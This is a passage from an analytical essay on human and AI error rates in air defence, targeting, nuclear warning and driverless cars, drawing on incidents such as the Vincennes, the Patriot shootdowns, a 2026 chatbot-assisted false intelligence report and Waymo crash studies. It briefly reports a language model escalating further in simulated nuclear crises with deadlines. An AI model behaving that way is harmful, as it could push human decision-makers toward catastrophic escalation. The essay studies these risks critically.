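On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Its Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and displayed them to the crew. The American inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, had the system's data tapes, which showed an airliner climbing steadily along its normal route and transmitting a civilian identification code. But the crew told their captain, Will Rogers, that it was an F-14 fighter descending towards them. One operator had picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because he had left his equipment set to the airport's range while the airliner flew on. Rogers decided to fire less than four minutes after hearing of a possible threat.

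Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might have held fire if he had relied on its data alone. Fogarty attributed the false reports to stress and to the crew unconsciously fitting the data to the attack they expected. He also held Iran partly responsible for letting an airliner fly over a sea battle.

The tapes support the verdict's central point, although the verdict also suited a navy that had spent heavily on Aegis. But the system's design did contribute. The ship's large screens did not show altitude, so an operator had to read it from a small display and work out from successive numbers whether the aircraft was climbing. Later researchers found another possible cause. The ships' shared tracking network had given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a distant military aircraft that was descending, so anyone who looked up the old number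 would have got correct data for the military aircraft instead of the airliner.

The inquiry also recorded a second person's judgement of the same event, which near misses hardly ever provide. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, followed the same aircraft and decided it was no threat. But he was not in a gunfight, so the two captains faced different conditions.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the crews of American Patriot air-defence batteries made the opposite mistake by trusting the machine too much. On 23 March a battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Tornado did not answer the identification signal, probably because of a power fault its crew did not know about. The Patriot crew had about a minute to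 decide, and fired in self-defence.

The British board of inquiry found several contributing factors and did not single out one person. It found the computer's criteria for such missiles too broad for the threat in Iraq. The crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had not concentrated on spotting false alarms. Their full communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

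Ten days later Patriot missiles destroyed an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), the former soldier Paul Scharre describes how the crew was ordered to make the launchers ready and the computer, which was in automatic mode, fired. Messmer (2025) points out in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that the Patriot errors happened "despite human operators being in the loop". On Scharre's account, nobody made a separate decision to fire at the F/A-18, so the operators' presence was not much of a check.

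The third case is the least well documented. On 8 January 2020, Iran was expecting a reply to the missiles it had fired hours earlier at American forces in Iraq. A Revolutionary Guard air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran's civil aviation investigators reported in 2021 that the crew had moved the launcher and failed to realign it, so its display was wrong by 107 degrees. An airliner leaving Tehran's airport therefore appeared to be approaching the city. The operator tried to report the target, but the message did not reach the command centre. He fired without the required approval, and fired again about 30 seconds later.

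This account attributes most of the error to the operator and the crew who moved the launcher. A Canadian government team examining the case the same year agreed that the operator had probably acted on his own and found no evidence of a deliberate plot. But it held senior Iranian officials responsible for leaving the airspace open on a night when they expected an attack. An Iranian general had said that the operator had ten seconds to decide, though he commanded the force that fired and had an interest in making the mistake look hard to avoid. The misalignment also explains only the error in direction, since it would not have changed the aircraft's altitude or speed on the display.

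### What air defence can show about nuclear warning

In all three cases, people who expected an attack had to judge quickly, from machine-processed data, whether a radar track was an attack. Their expectation matters most for a nuclear baseline, because none of the American warning conferences in the public record took place in a nuclear crisis. The cases suggest that expecting an attack can lead a crew to misread a correct display, as on the Vincennes, or to accept a doubtful one.

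The air defence cases also differ greatly from the nuclear false alarms. The people who judged the track also controlled the weapon, whereas a nuclear warning officer can only pass a report on, so the submarine B-59 is a closer match than Petrov's bunker. There was also a real aircraft in each air defence case, so a second radar would have confirmed the track and might have made the crew more confident. In the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, no missiles had been launched, and a working sensor of another kind could show that.

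Air-defence crews have also failed to respond to real attacks. In May 1987, 14 months before the Vincennes fired, an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Stark had not fired in its own defence, and officers in the Gulf in 1988 knew that hesitation could get sailors killed. Navies therefore have evidence of crews both firing at false threats and failing to fire at real ones, while nuclear warning crews have no comparable case of a missed attack.

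Collections of nuclear near misses contain only incidents that ended well, and a list of shootdowns has the opposite selection bias. It omits the airliners that crews looked at and correctly left alone, and nobody publishes how many there were.

The Patriot record comes closest to supplying that number. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units, so the number of times a unit could have observed a friendly aircraft ran into the millions. The same two shootdowns then produce three very different rates:

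- about one for every 20,000 sorties
- less than one for every million possible observations
- two of the 11 targets that Patriots engaged, or 18%, since the other nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles

The board treated the first two figures as an explanation, because with so many friendly aircraft flying, even a very rare error will eventually kill somebody. A pilot might find the third figure more relevant. The board blamed a poor identification system, weak data links between units, and largely automatic operation. It recommended giving operators more control.

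More human control does not guarantee a better result. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, also an Aegis ship, mistook two American jets returning from Yemen for cruise missiles and fired at both (Task & Purpose). One crew ejected, and the missile aimed at the other jet narrowly missed. The navy's inquiry called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and said his team had been unable to help him regain an accurate picture (The Washington Times, 2025). The carrier group's staff got their first sign of the mistake from the group's lawyer, who noticed friendly markings on a track that others had labelled a missile (Air Force Times, 2025).

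Observers can disagree at first even about which type of weapon was involved. While a friendly-fire incident in Kuwait was still under investigation, New Lines Magazine reported that most observers blamed a Patriot battery but anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti fighter. An evaluator who had immediately recorded the incident as a machine error might have had to reclassify it as a human error.

### The report about a Chinese ship

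In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN disclosed the episode in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). No official account exists. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that Central Command, which runs American forces in the region, did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

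Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes passages from CNN's story, which had four anonymous sources. In those passages, all four said that the military made plans to intercept the ship, two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said that aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials examined the intelligence report more closely and found that a special operations analyst had produced it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war".

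The last remark is one person's opinion. A boarding would have been a serious provocation, but China might have responded with only a protest. The sources also leave out most of what a comparison needs. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports that CNN could not find out what the cargo was, but it also wrongly credits the analyst with finding the error. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) adds that the analyst had asked the chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest. Nobody has said which model it was, what the manifest contained or what the analyst checked.

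Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, thinks the episode looks like a textbook example of automation bias, but acknowledges that outsiders don't know how the analyst used the chatbot. It would be automation bias if the analyst trusted a confident answer, but a different problem if the analyst had no time to check it or no specialist to ask.

American intelligence made a very similar mistake without AI in 1993. Officials were sure that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American ships and aircraft followed it for weeks, until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found no such ingredients. People can therefore make this kind of mistake without a chatbot, and hold on to it for much longer. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer whom Keating interviewed, says that there were always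 bad analysts who never questioned where their data came from, but that AI makes it easier for them to be confident and harder for them to see the source.

The Yinhe case shows only that such an error was possible without AI. Finding out whether AI makes it more common would require knowing how many cargo reports analysts write with and without a chatbot, and how many of each turn out to be false. By the definitions used for the nuclear incidents, the initiating error of 2026 was mixed, because the chatbot misread the cargo and the analyst passed the reading on. The recovery was human, but it came only after everyone who turned the report into a plan had missed the error.

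### The school in Minab

An Associated Press investigation found that at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. It did not establish the number of munitions or a complete list of the dead (95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026)). Iranian state media report 168 dead, most of them children. The US government has not accepted responsibility, and DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, relays a Bloomberg report that senior officials intended to withhold the Pentagon's findings until after the November elections.

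The only published official findings come from a United Nations fact-finding mission. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact and was not damaged by a stray missile. The White House and State Department rejected the mission's report. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes passages in which the mission found that the United States had acted with "recklessness" and cited civil society organisations that thought the most likely explanation was a failure to verify the target, including reliance on outdated intelligence. That explanation is compatible with an intended hit, since a force can aim at a building on purpose without knowing its current use.

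Almost everything else about the cause comes from unnamed officials. The building was once part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites satellite images showing that by 2016 a fence separated it from the base and the school had its own entrance. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. Commanders also had the option of ordering a separate check of the underlying intelligence, but it is unclear whether they did.

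Sources disagree about the part AI played in the strike on a school in Iran. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and called the strike "human error in wartime", according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. But the same article describes a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former military leaders who think the compound was probably on a list that people had built over decades, and that human reviewers would have looked at it again in the day or two before the strike.

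By September the reported conclusion had changed. CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, lists three causes found by the Pentagon's investigators: poor intelligence, old images and over-reliance on AI. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven, Palantir's targeting software, to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence. If both statements are true, nobody was checking for such faults, because the staff had left the task to Maven and Maven was not doing it.

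An analyst without AI could easily have made the initial error, because the database entry was wrong years before the war and anyone who relied on it would have seen the site listed as a naval building. Looking at newer pictures could have avoided the error, since commercial images from 2018 showed painted walls and a football pitch, and a person had spotted the change. The retired general Jack Shanahan, who once ran the Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. AI more likely contributed to the failure to catch the error, if officers checked less because they thought the software was checking.

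AI may also have mattered by increasing the number of strikes. Keating writes that Maven made it possible for American forces to hit about 1,000 targets on the first day. Suppose that one in every 1,000 listed targets is a building that has changed use. A force that strikes 1,000 targets would hit one such building on average, while a force that has time to prepare only 100 would have about a 10% chance of hitting any. By allowing ten times as many strikes, software can raise the expected number of mistaken ones tenfold even if the error rate stays the same.

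Better software might also have prevented the strike. Some targeting specialists want software to compare the database with public maps and send any mismatch to a person. According to Keating, Palantir has since changed Maven so that it rechecks its intelligence before making a recommendation.

### Error rates for military AI

Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 include one human baseline. According to Military Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. Maven's figure fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The human figure presumably fell too, but Military Times does not give it, so only overall performance can be compared. The percentages also combine different errors, since mistaking a lorry for a tank and overlooking the tank would both count as wrong, and they are too old to describe current software.

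The magazine +972 reported that Lavender, a system that Israel used to choose targets in Gaza, was wrong up to 10% of the time. No one has published the error rate of officers who chose such targets by hand, so there is no human baseline to compare it with.

In one strike, it is clearer what would have happened without the AI. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, recounts from a book by Katrina Manson that during the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State's leader in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a farm worker who was a passenger in the vehicle, lost an arm, and his two friends were killed. He says they were on their way home from work, but the American military rejected his claim. Without the software, the vehicle would probably have driven away unnoticed. Maven detected the vehicle correctly, so an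 accuracy test would have counted the detection as a success.

American forces introduced Maven in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi finds no evidence that it reduced civilian harm there and reports that harm increased. But the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year, so comparing harm before and after Maven's introduction cannot isolate the software's effect. The number of strikes in which Maven helped is still classified, so outside researchers cannot calculate the rate of civilian harm per Maven-assisted strike.

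### Driverless cars and the miles behind a crash rate

Driverless cars are an example of a baseline for which the exposure, measured in miles driven, is public. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes its mileage. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo compared its crashes with those of human drivers. Their method has several steps, each of which can change the result.

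The researchers first had to count the same kinds of crashes for Waymo's cars and human drivers. Waymo must report even light contact to the federal road-safety regulator, but most figures for human drivers come from police reports, which leave out many small collisions. The researchers therefore compared crashes serious enough to appear in both records, such as those that injured somebody or set off an airbag.

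They then took the human figures from the counties where Waymo operates, kept only ordinary passenger vehicles, and left out motorways, which the taxis did not yet use with passengers. Within each area they gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. This weighting can change whether the taxis appear safer than human drivers. In a hypothetical city, human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles in the centre and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving in the centre, so their average is 2.8. A taxi fleet that does four-fifths of its driving in the centre should be compared with a benchmark of 5.2. If the fleet has 4 crashes per million miles, its crash rate is 43% above the city's human average but 23% below the rate for human drivers on the same mix of streets.

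A third adjustment accounts for human crashes that are never reported to the police. The regulator estimated in 2023, partly from a telephone survey, that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so the researchers divided the recorded human rate by 0.68. The correction favours Waymo, but without it an 80% reduction in injury crashes would shrink only to 71%.

After these adjustments, Waymo had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injury or death. The second figure is much less certain because it is based on two crashes, where human drivers would have had about 13. The true reduction could be from 39% to 99%. By September 2025, Waymo's published total had reached 127 million miles, with about 90% fewer serious crashes.

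These comparisons are with the average driver, and the average includes people who are drunk, asleep or looking at a phone. Waymo has also used a stricter baseline, a computer model of a sober driver whose eyes never leave the road, though no real driver is that attentive. When its engineers reconstructed fatal crashes in simulation, the model driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%. That lead is far smaller than the one over the average driver, and it comes from a small set of crashes. A regulator deciding whether the taxis save lives needs to compare them with the average driver. The attentive model is the baseline an engineer needs when asking whether a particular crash was avoidable.

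Even the attentive driver can be defined too narrowly. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. The company said that the car had braked from 17 to under 6 miles an hour, and that, according to its model, an attentive driver would have hit the child at about 14. But the model covers only what the driver does after the child appears, not how fast the driver chose to go before then. A careful parent outside a school at that hour might already have been driving more slowly.

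Outside critics mostly object to what the totals leave out. Waymo's own staff wrote the main studies, although they published their data. The insurer Swiss Re worked with the company on a study of 25.3 million miles that used liability claims instead of police reports, and found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The study also compared the taxis with only newer human-driven cars, so that older cars would not make the taxis look safer, and the reduction was still 90%. Missy Cummings, an engineer who has advised the regulator, found in early Californian data that driverless taxis had more non-fatal crashes per mile than people did. Her count gave much more weight to minor collisions.

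Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the mileage is still too small to support claims about deaths. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have caused only one or two deaths over Waymo's 127 million miles. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. The same arithmetic limits what can be concluded from a clean nuclear record.

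A fleet can also repeat one mistake everywhere, because every car runs the same software. In the autumn of 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded about 20 occasions on which Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses, some of them after the company had tried to fix the fault. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally, but not because of one shared error. However, a successful repair also reaches the whole fleet, while human drivers can't all be corrected at once. Remote staff can also advise Waymo's cars on request in confusing situations, so even this benchmark measures software with human support.

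### How much safer the public wants the machine to be

Matching the average driver would not satisfy most people. Liu, Yang and Xu surveyed about 500 people in the Chinese city of Tianjin for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), and concluded that driverless cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. An 80% reduction in injury crashes means one-fifth as many, so Waymo's figures would meet that demand for injuries, but nobody can tell yet whether they would for deaths.

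People want driverless cars to be safer than the average driver partly because they rate their own driving highly. In *Safer Than the Average Human Driver (Who Is Less Safe Than Me)?* (2019), the psychologist Michael Nees found that most respondents thought themselves safer than average and wanted a driverless car to be safer than they were. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan reached a similar conclusion in 2021. To someone who claims to be twice as safe as the average driver, a car five times as safe as average would seem only 2.5 times as safe as their own driving.

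People don't always act as they tell surveys they would. By spring 2025 Waymo's customers were taking more than 250,000 paid rides a week, long before anyone could show that the cars caused fewer deaths. Those customers chose the risk, though pedestrians around them did not. Nobody can opt out of a nuclear warning system, so the figure of four to five is at best a hint of what the public would demand of one.

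### Applying the same steps to nuclear warning

| Step | Driverless cars | Nuclear warning |
|---|---|---|
| Count the same error for people and machine | Crashes with an injury or an airbag | Possible for false alarms, not for missed attacks |
| Measure exposure | Miles driven | American conference counts to 1983, without the signals that software discarded |
| Match the conditions | Same cities, districts and road types | Possible for quiet periods, if governments replay recorded sensor data; no nuclear crisis to match |
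| Correct for unrecorded errors | Driver surveys and insurance claims | No second record outside government |
| Compare with the average person | Police and mileage data | Possible from duty logs, which are secret |
| Compare with an attentive person | Computer model | Exercises, in which crews know that they are being tested |
| Count the worst outcome | Too few deaths so far | No launches, which gives only an upper limit |

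A government with access to its own recordings could make the most progress comparing AI with humans in sensor processing. It could replay a year of harmless signals to new software and to crews who had not seen them, then count how many signals each passed on.

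## How experts use near misses to argue for or against AI

Until a government runs a replay like that and publishes the results, experts will keep arguing mostly from the incidents already on record. They rarely name the human baseline they use, but it often determines what they conclude.

### Human judgement as the last barrier

Nazir and Imtiaz argue in detail that people must decide. They say Petrov could overrule his console because he understood how the satellites worked, knew they could fail, feared nuclear war and had enough time to think. They expect AI to erode those conditions. An official who gets a confident launch warning from a model has little basis for doubting it if nobody can reconstruct the model's reasoning, and faster weapons leave less time to look for reasons to doubt it. Messmer, of Chatham House, adds that there is very little data from real nuclear crises to train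 an AI system on, and that a system trained on other crises might misread a nuclear one.

Much of this is testable, since a government could find out how well its officers understand their warning software and how many minutes they would have to assess an alert. The evidence that people would use those minutes well is much weaker, because it comes mainly from Petrov. Relying on his case means comparing AI with the best operator on record, who was also unusually expert. A critic can reply that the next officer on the rota might have believed the warning.

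Nazir and Imtiaz also write that if Petrov had reported an attack, Soviet retaliation "would have been almost certain". Messmer writes that he "saved the world from inadvertent nuclear escalation". In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) write more cautiously that a report from him "could have" led the leadership to retaliate.

The claim that retaliation was "almost certain" is very hard to defend. For retaliation to be 95% likely, the three command centres above Petrov and the political leadership would each have needed about a 99% chance of letting the false alarm through (0.99^4 ≈ 0.96). If each had a 50% chance of stopping it, the chance of retaliation would have been about 6%. Nobody knows the real figures, but radar would soon have contradicted the alarm.

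The claim that Petrov saved the world also undermines the case for human judgement, because everyone above him was human too. If reporting the alarm as real would almost certainly have led to retaliation, then nearly all of those generals and leaders would have accepted a false alarm, and Petrov was an exception in an unreliable chain of command. If they would probably have caught the mistake, the chain of command looks much more reliable, but Petrov probably did not save the world.

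Nazir and Imtiaz support a "default-to-delay" rule, under which a warning system slows down when it receives data it cannot interpret. They describe this as building into the system what Petrov did by instinct, and so concede that a machine could do part of his job. They don't discuss the risk that a real attack might also trigger the delay. No warning system has ever recorded a nuclear attack, so one might look like an anomaly.

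### A 94% accuracy rate with nothing beside it

The same article mentions an AI targeting system that India used in its conflict with Pakistan in May 2025. The system had a claimed accuracy of 94%, and Nazir and Imtiaz conclude from this that one strike in 17 is potentially wrong.

They give no error rate for people doing the same job, so readers cannot tell whether the system made mistaken strikes more or less likely. In the Pentagon's figures for Maven, human analysts were wrong about one time in six. An error rate that sounds alarming on its own can look good next to a human rate like that, but the tasks were different, so the comparison does not show that the Indian system was better than an analyst.

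Accuracy also differs from the share of strikes that hit the right target. Suppose a system examines 1,000 objects, of which 50 are missile launchers, and correctly classifies 94% of the launchers and 94% of everything else. It flags 47 launchers and 57 harmless objects, so 55% of its targets are wrong. If 900 of the 1,000 objects were launchers, fewer than 1% of its targets would be wrong. Converting 94% accuracy into a rate of mistaken strikes therefore requires knowing what share of the objects were launchers.

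Nazir and Imtiaz could answer that the human error rate is irrelevant. A single wrong strike on a missile that might carry a nuclear warhead could be disastrous, so an error rate can be too high however well people would have done. That position is reasonable, but it sets an absolute limit, which human targeting staff would also have to meet.

### Zero tolerance for failure

In a debate in Washington, Paul Scharre, who led a Pentagon working group on autonomous weapons, argued for the strictest limit of all. Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* reports that he opposed even a limited use of AI to analyse incoming data in a nuclear crisis, arguing that AI is "nowhere near reliable enough for applications that require zero tolerance for failures". His opponent, the former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro, wanted AI to speed up the analysis, but neither of them wanted it to decide whether to launch.

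Nobody can show that the human chain meets Scharre's standard either. Barrett and colleagues calculated that its record without an accidental launch is still compatible with a risk of up to 8% a year, and it has repeatedly alerted senior officers to harmless events. Zero risk is impossible for any force that can launch, so a government that insisted on it would have to give up its weapons. A more workable standard would be that AI must not add to the existing risk, but applying it would require measuring that risk.

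Scharre's comparison with driverless cars also leaves out the rate for human drivers. He points out that the cars have plenty of data to learn from and still kill people. Human drivers kill people too, and Waymo's cars have had far fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers.

His argument about rare situations is better. He expects that an AI system might perform well in peacetime, leading its operators to stop checking it, and then fail in a crisis unlike anything in its training data. In an invented example, a system might misjudge one alarm in 10,000 in peacetime and one in ten in a crisis. With about 98 possible threats a year, the rate seen in 1979 and 1980, its crews would wait a century on average for the first peacetime mistake. In a crisis with ten alarms, there would be a 65% chance of at least one mistake, and the crews would have no experience of catching one.

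Scharre claims that AI cannot adapt to novel conditions, whereas people "can flexibly respond" to them. Some people did, such as the officers who doubted the Thule radar in 1960. But the crew of the Vincennes, also in a situation new to them, mistook a climbing airliner for an attacker. Scharre's claim about AI is too sweeping for current models, which solve many problems they have never seen before. No one yet knows, though, whether warning software could handle a strange satellite signal, or how well an ordinary crew would.

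Mineiro replied that an intercontinental missile takes at most half an hour to arrive, so every minute that staff spend working out what is happening leaves the president a minute less to decide. Messmer agrees that AI could reduce the danger if it gave leaders more time. But software that made the warning crew's first judgement instantly would save only about three minutes. That would help most when a submarine close to the coast leaves only a few minutes in all, but nobody would then have checked the software's judgement.

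### Automation to make up for human limits

The boldest published case for automation is about speed. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), Lowther and McGiffin argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons could leave an American president with six minutes or less to respond. They proposed that the president choose responses in advance, and that an AI system detect an attack, pick the matching response and order it. They saw serious drawbacks in three alternatives: preparing to absorb a first strike and then retaliate, striking first on intelligence of a coming attack, and placing missiles close enough to put adversaries under the same time pressure. War on the Rocks published a second article by them, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, in 2024.

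Their baseline is how the existing warning chain performs in the kind of attack it handles worst. If the chain needs more than six minutes and has only six, it fails every time, so almost any machine looks better. They count failures to respond in time, but they don't estimate how often their system would respond to an attack that was not happening, and they mention none of the false alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995. In 1995, Russian officers took about eight minutes to be sure that a Norwegian rocket was harmless, and a system built to respond within six minutes would have had to reach the same conclusion sooner.

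In a direct reply, *Whither Skynet?*, the weapons analyst Luke O'Brien (2019) disputes the time pressure. He notes that gliding missiles are slower than ordinary ones over a long route, and that submarines have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades. Singer's much shorter decision times assume that such missiles can avoid sensors until they are close. O'Brien and Singer may both be right, depending on the sensor. Satellites should still detect the heat of the launch, but the radar confirmation that American practice requires could come much later.

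O'Brien also objects that Lowther and McGiffin compare the present chain with a machine that receives good data. They cite the program that mastered the board game Go, in which both players can always see every piece. In a war, an enemy would feed the sensors false information and destroy some of them. O'Brien thinks people would struggle under these conditions but a computer "could quite possibly do far worse". He would rather spend the money on mobile command posts, or on equipping the president's aircraft to refuel in the air, so that leaders have more time to think.

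O'Brien wants AI to help analysts, and his example is a human failure that lists of near misses tend to leave out. In 1962 American intelligence photographed a Soviet cargo ship, the Aleksandrovsk, loading at a base known to store nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963. Meanwhile, American commanders had been planning to bomb and invade the island. Software that connected the pictures sooner would have been very valuable, but O'Brien chose this example already knowing that the ship mattered. A fair test would also count the innocent ships that the software would have flagged.

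Lowther and McGiffin praise AI for weighing options "in a thoroughly unemotional manner" but otherwise say almost nothing about tired or frightened people. Other supporters of automation argue from human weakness, and they have many examples to draw on. Monitoring sensors is dull work that software can do without sleep. The warning officer in Hawaii mistook a drill for an attack, and launch officers in Montana cheated on their tests.

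Supporters of AI who add up human errors also need to subtract the errors that people caught. Suppose people cause three false alarms a year, equipment causes another three, and people stop 99% of all six. On average, 0.06 false alarms a year get through. Replacing people with software removes the three alarms they cause, which counts in the software's favour, but the software must still stop 98% of the other three to match the old result. That is only slightly easier than the 99% people achieved. If the software stops only 90%, five times as many false alarms get through as before.

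A machine can lack emotion and still be unsteady under pressure. In Payne's simulated crises, GPT-5.2 escalated much further in the games with deadlines, although those games also had more threatening scenarios. Anyone comparing a frightened officer with a calm machine should check how that particular machine behaves when its instructions include a deadline.

Peters (2026), in *AI in the nuclear fight?*, supports a more limited use of AI. He thinks it could help people to "understand escalation pathways", the steps by which a crisis might grow into a nuclear war, but says that "responsible actors cannot cede to a computer the decision to employ" nuclear weapons. The human baseline for such a system is a planner or adviser, whose forecasts may also be poor. Nazir and Imtiaz warn that planners could take simulated results too literally. If a pre-emptive strike came out best in six of ten AI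 wargames, planners might remember those six when a real crisis began. Ten runs of one model are much weaker evidence than ten independent forecasts.

### People who act on what AI tells them

Some experts reject the comparison between human and machine decisions altogether. As early as 2018, RAND's *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?* argued that AI could make nuclear war more likely without controlling a weapon. Singer develops this idea, claiming that no leader would hand over the decision to use nuclear weapons. He adds that armed forces have little reason to want AI to make it, since nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners have usually chosen in advance. He sees the danger in how AI affects the people who decide, by feeding an arms race, making deception easier and helping to steer weapons that leave leaders less time.

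Singer in effect makes a different comparison, between a leader with time and reliable information and the same leader with less of both. He uses the Cuban missile crisis as evidence, because American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days and dropped them after further argument. Leaders with six minutes might have to act on the first idea anyone suggested. The example supports his point about time, but it can't show how much of the lost time is due to AI and how much is due to faster missiles that governments would have built anyway.

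His claim that leaders would not even ask an AI system for advice is less secure. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs wargames at Stanford University, told Futurism that she has heard senior American commanders ask for this kind of help, which would draw on wargame results during a crisis. This is one researcher's recollection, and the commanders were not presidents, but such commanders would brief one. *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) reports that specialists also worry that decisions about nuclear and conventional weapons are getting harder to keep apart. If so, AI that an armed force bought for conventional war could still influence a nuclear decision.

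Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, bases his argument on the false report about the Chinese ship. He stresses that the chatbot misled people while they were directly supervising it, which is a good reason to doubt that supervision alone is enough. But he also writes that the incident "could have genuinely led to the extinction of the species". CNN's sources described preparations to board a ship. Extinction would have required China to respond with force, the fighting to become nuclear, and the war to kill everyone. Biddle gives no probability for any of these steps, so his claim has the same weakness as the claim that retaliation was "almost certain" in 1983.

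The psychologist Paul Slovic and Herbert Lin, who had earlier discussed the 1979 alarm, cite an experiment instead of an incident. In *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), they describe a survey of nearly 3,000 American adults, who read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win, and about a nuclear strike on a city that would end it sooner with no more American troops killed. Among participants told that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% preferred it to continuing the ground war, compared with 27.6% of those told it would kill two million. Slovic and Lin call this psychic numbing, in which people's feelings stop increasing in proportion to the number of victims.

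Participants then saw both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for using one or the other rose to 40%. The effect on the expected number of deaths depends on which strike people had seen first. Imagine that one randomly chosen participant makes the decision, and that nobody supports both strikes in the second round:

| Strikes on offer | Expected civilian deaths from the strike |
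|---|---|
| Only the one that kills 100,000 | about 32,000 |
| Only the one that kills two million | about 552,000 |
| Both | about 137,000 |

By this measure, adding the larger strike to a list of options with only the smaller one makes the result about four times worse, and adding the smaller strike to a list with only the larger one cuts the deaths by three quarters. An AI system that drafts options for a president could therefore greatly change the decision without stating anything false.

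The survey did not include AI, however. It measured how members of the public choose when they have accurate casualty estimates, which gives a low human baseline. Slovic and Lin infer that AI would make matters worse by sending people more information than they can digest, some of it false. That is plausible, and their findings also suggest that more accurate AI would not fix the problem alone. But the same result weakens the case for relying on human judgement as the final safeguard. To measure the effect of AI, researchers would have to give the same choices to people with and without its advice, preferably people who have advised a government.

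### Automating a threat on purpose

Singer's view that no leader would delegate a launch assumes that leaders want to keep control. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, describe a motive for giving some of it up. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite destruction in return. Handing the decision to a machine makes it harder for a leader to back down, which may make the threat more believable. The economist Thomas Schelling made a similar argument about two drivers heading for a collision, where one can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel.

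Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in Britain on 117 members of parliament and two samples of the public, one of 800 people and one of about 1,060. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacks its forces there. In one version President Vladimir Putin decides whether to launch, and in another an AI system launches automatically.

According to the 2026 article, automation made the threats more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz's original results are more mixed. Both public samples thought nuclear use was more likely with automation, by 12 percentage points in the first. Members of parliament put the likelihood at about 39% with or without automation, but they were still about nine points less likely to support defying the automated threat, perhaps because nobody can bargain with a computer.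 In the second public sample, the difference in willingness to back down was not statistically significant, so only the first public sample clearly showed both effects.

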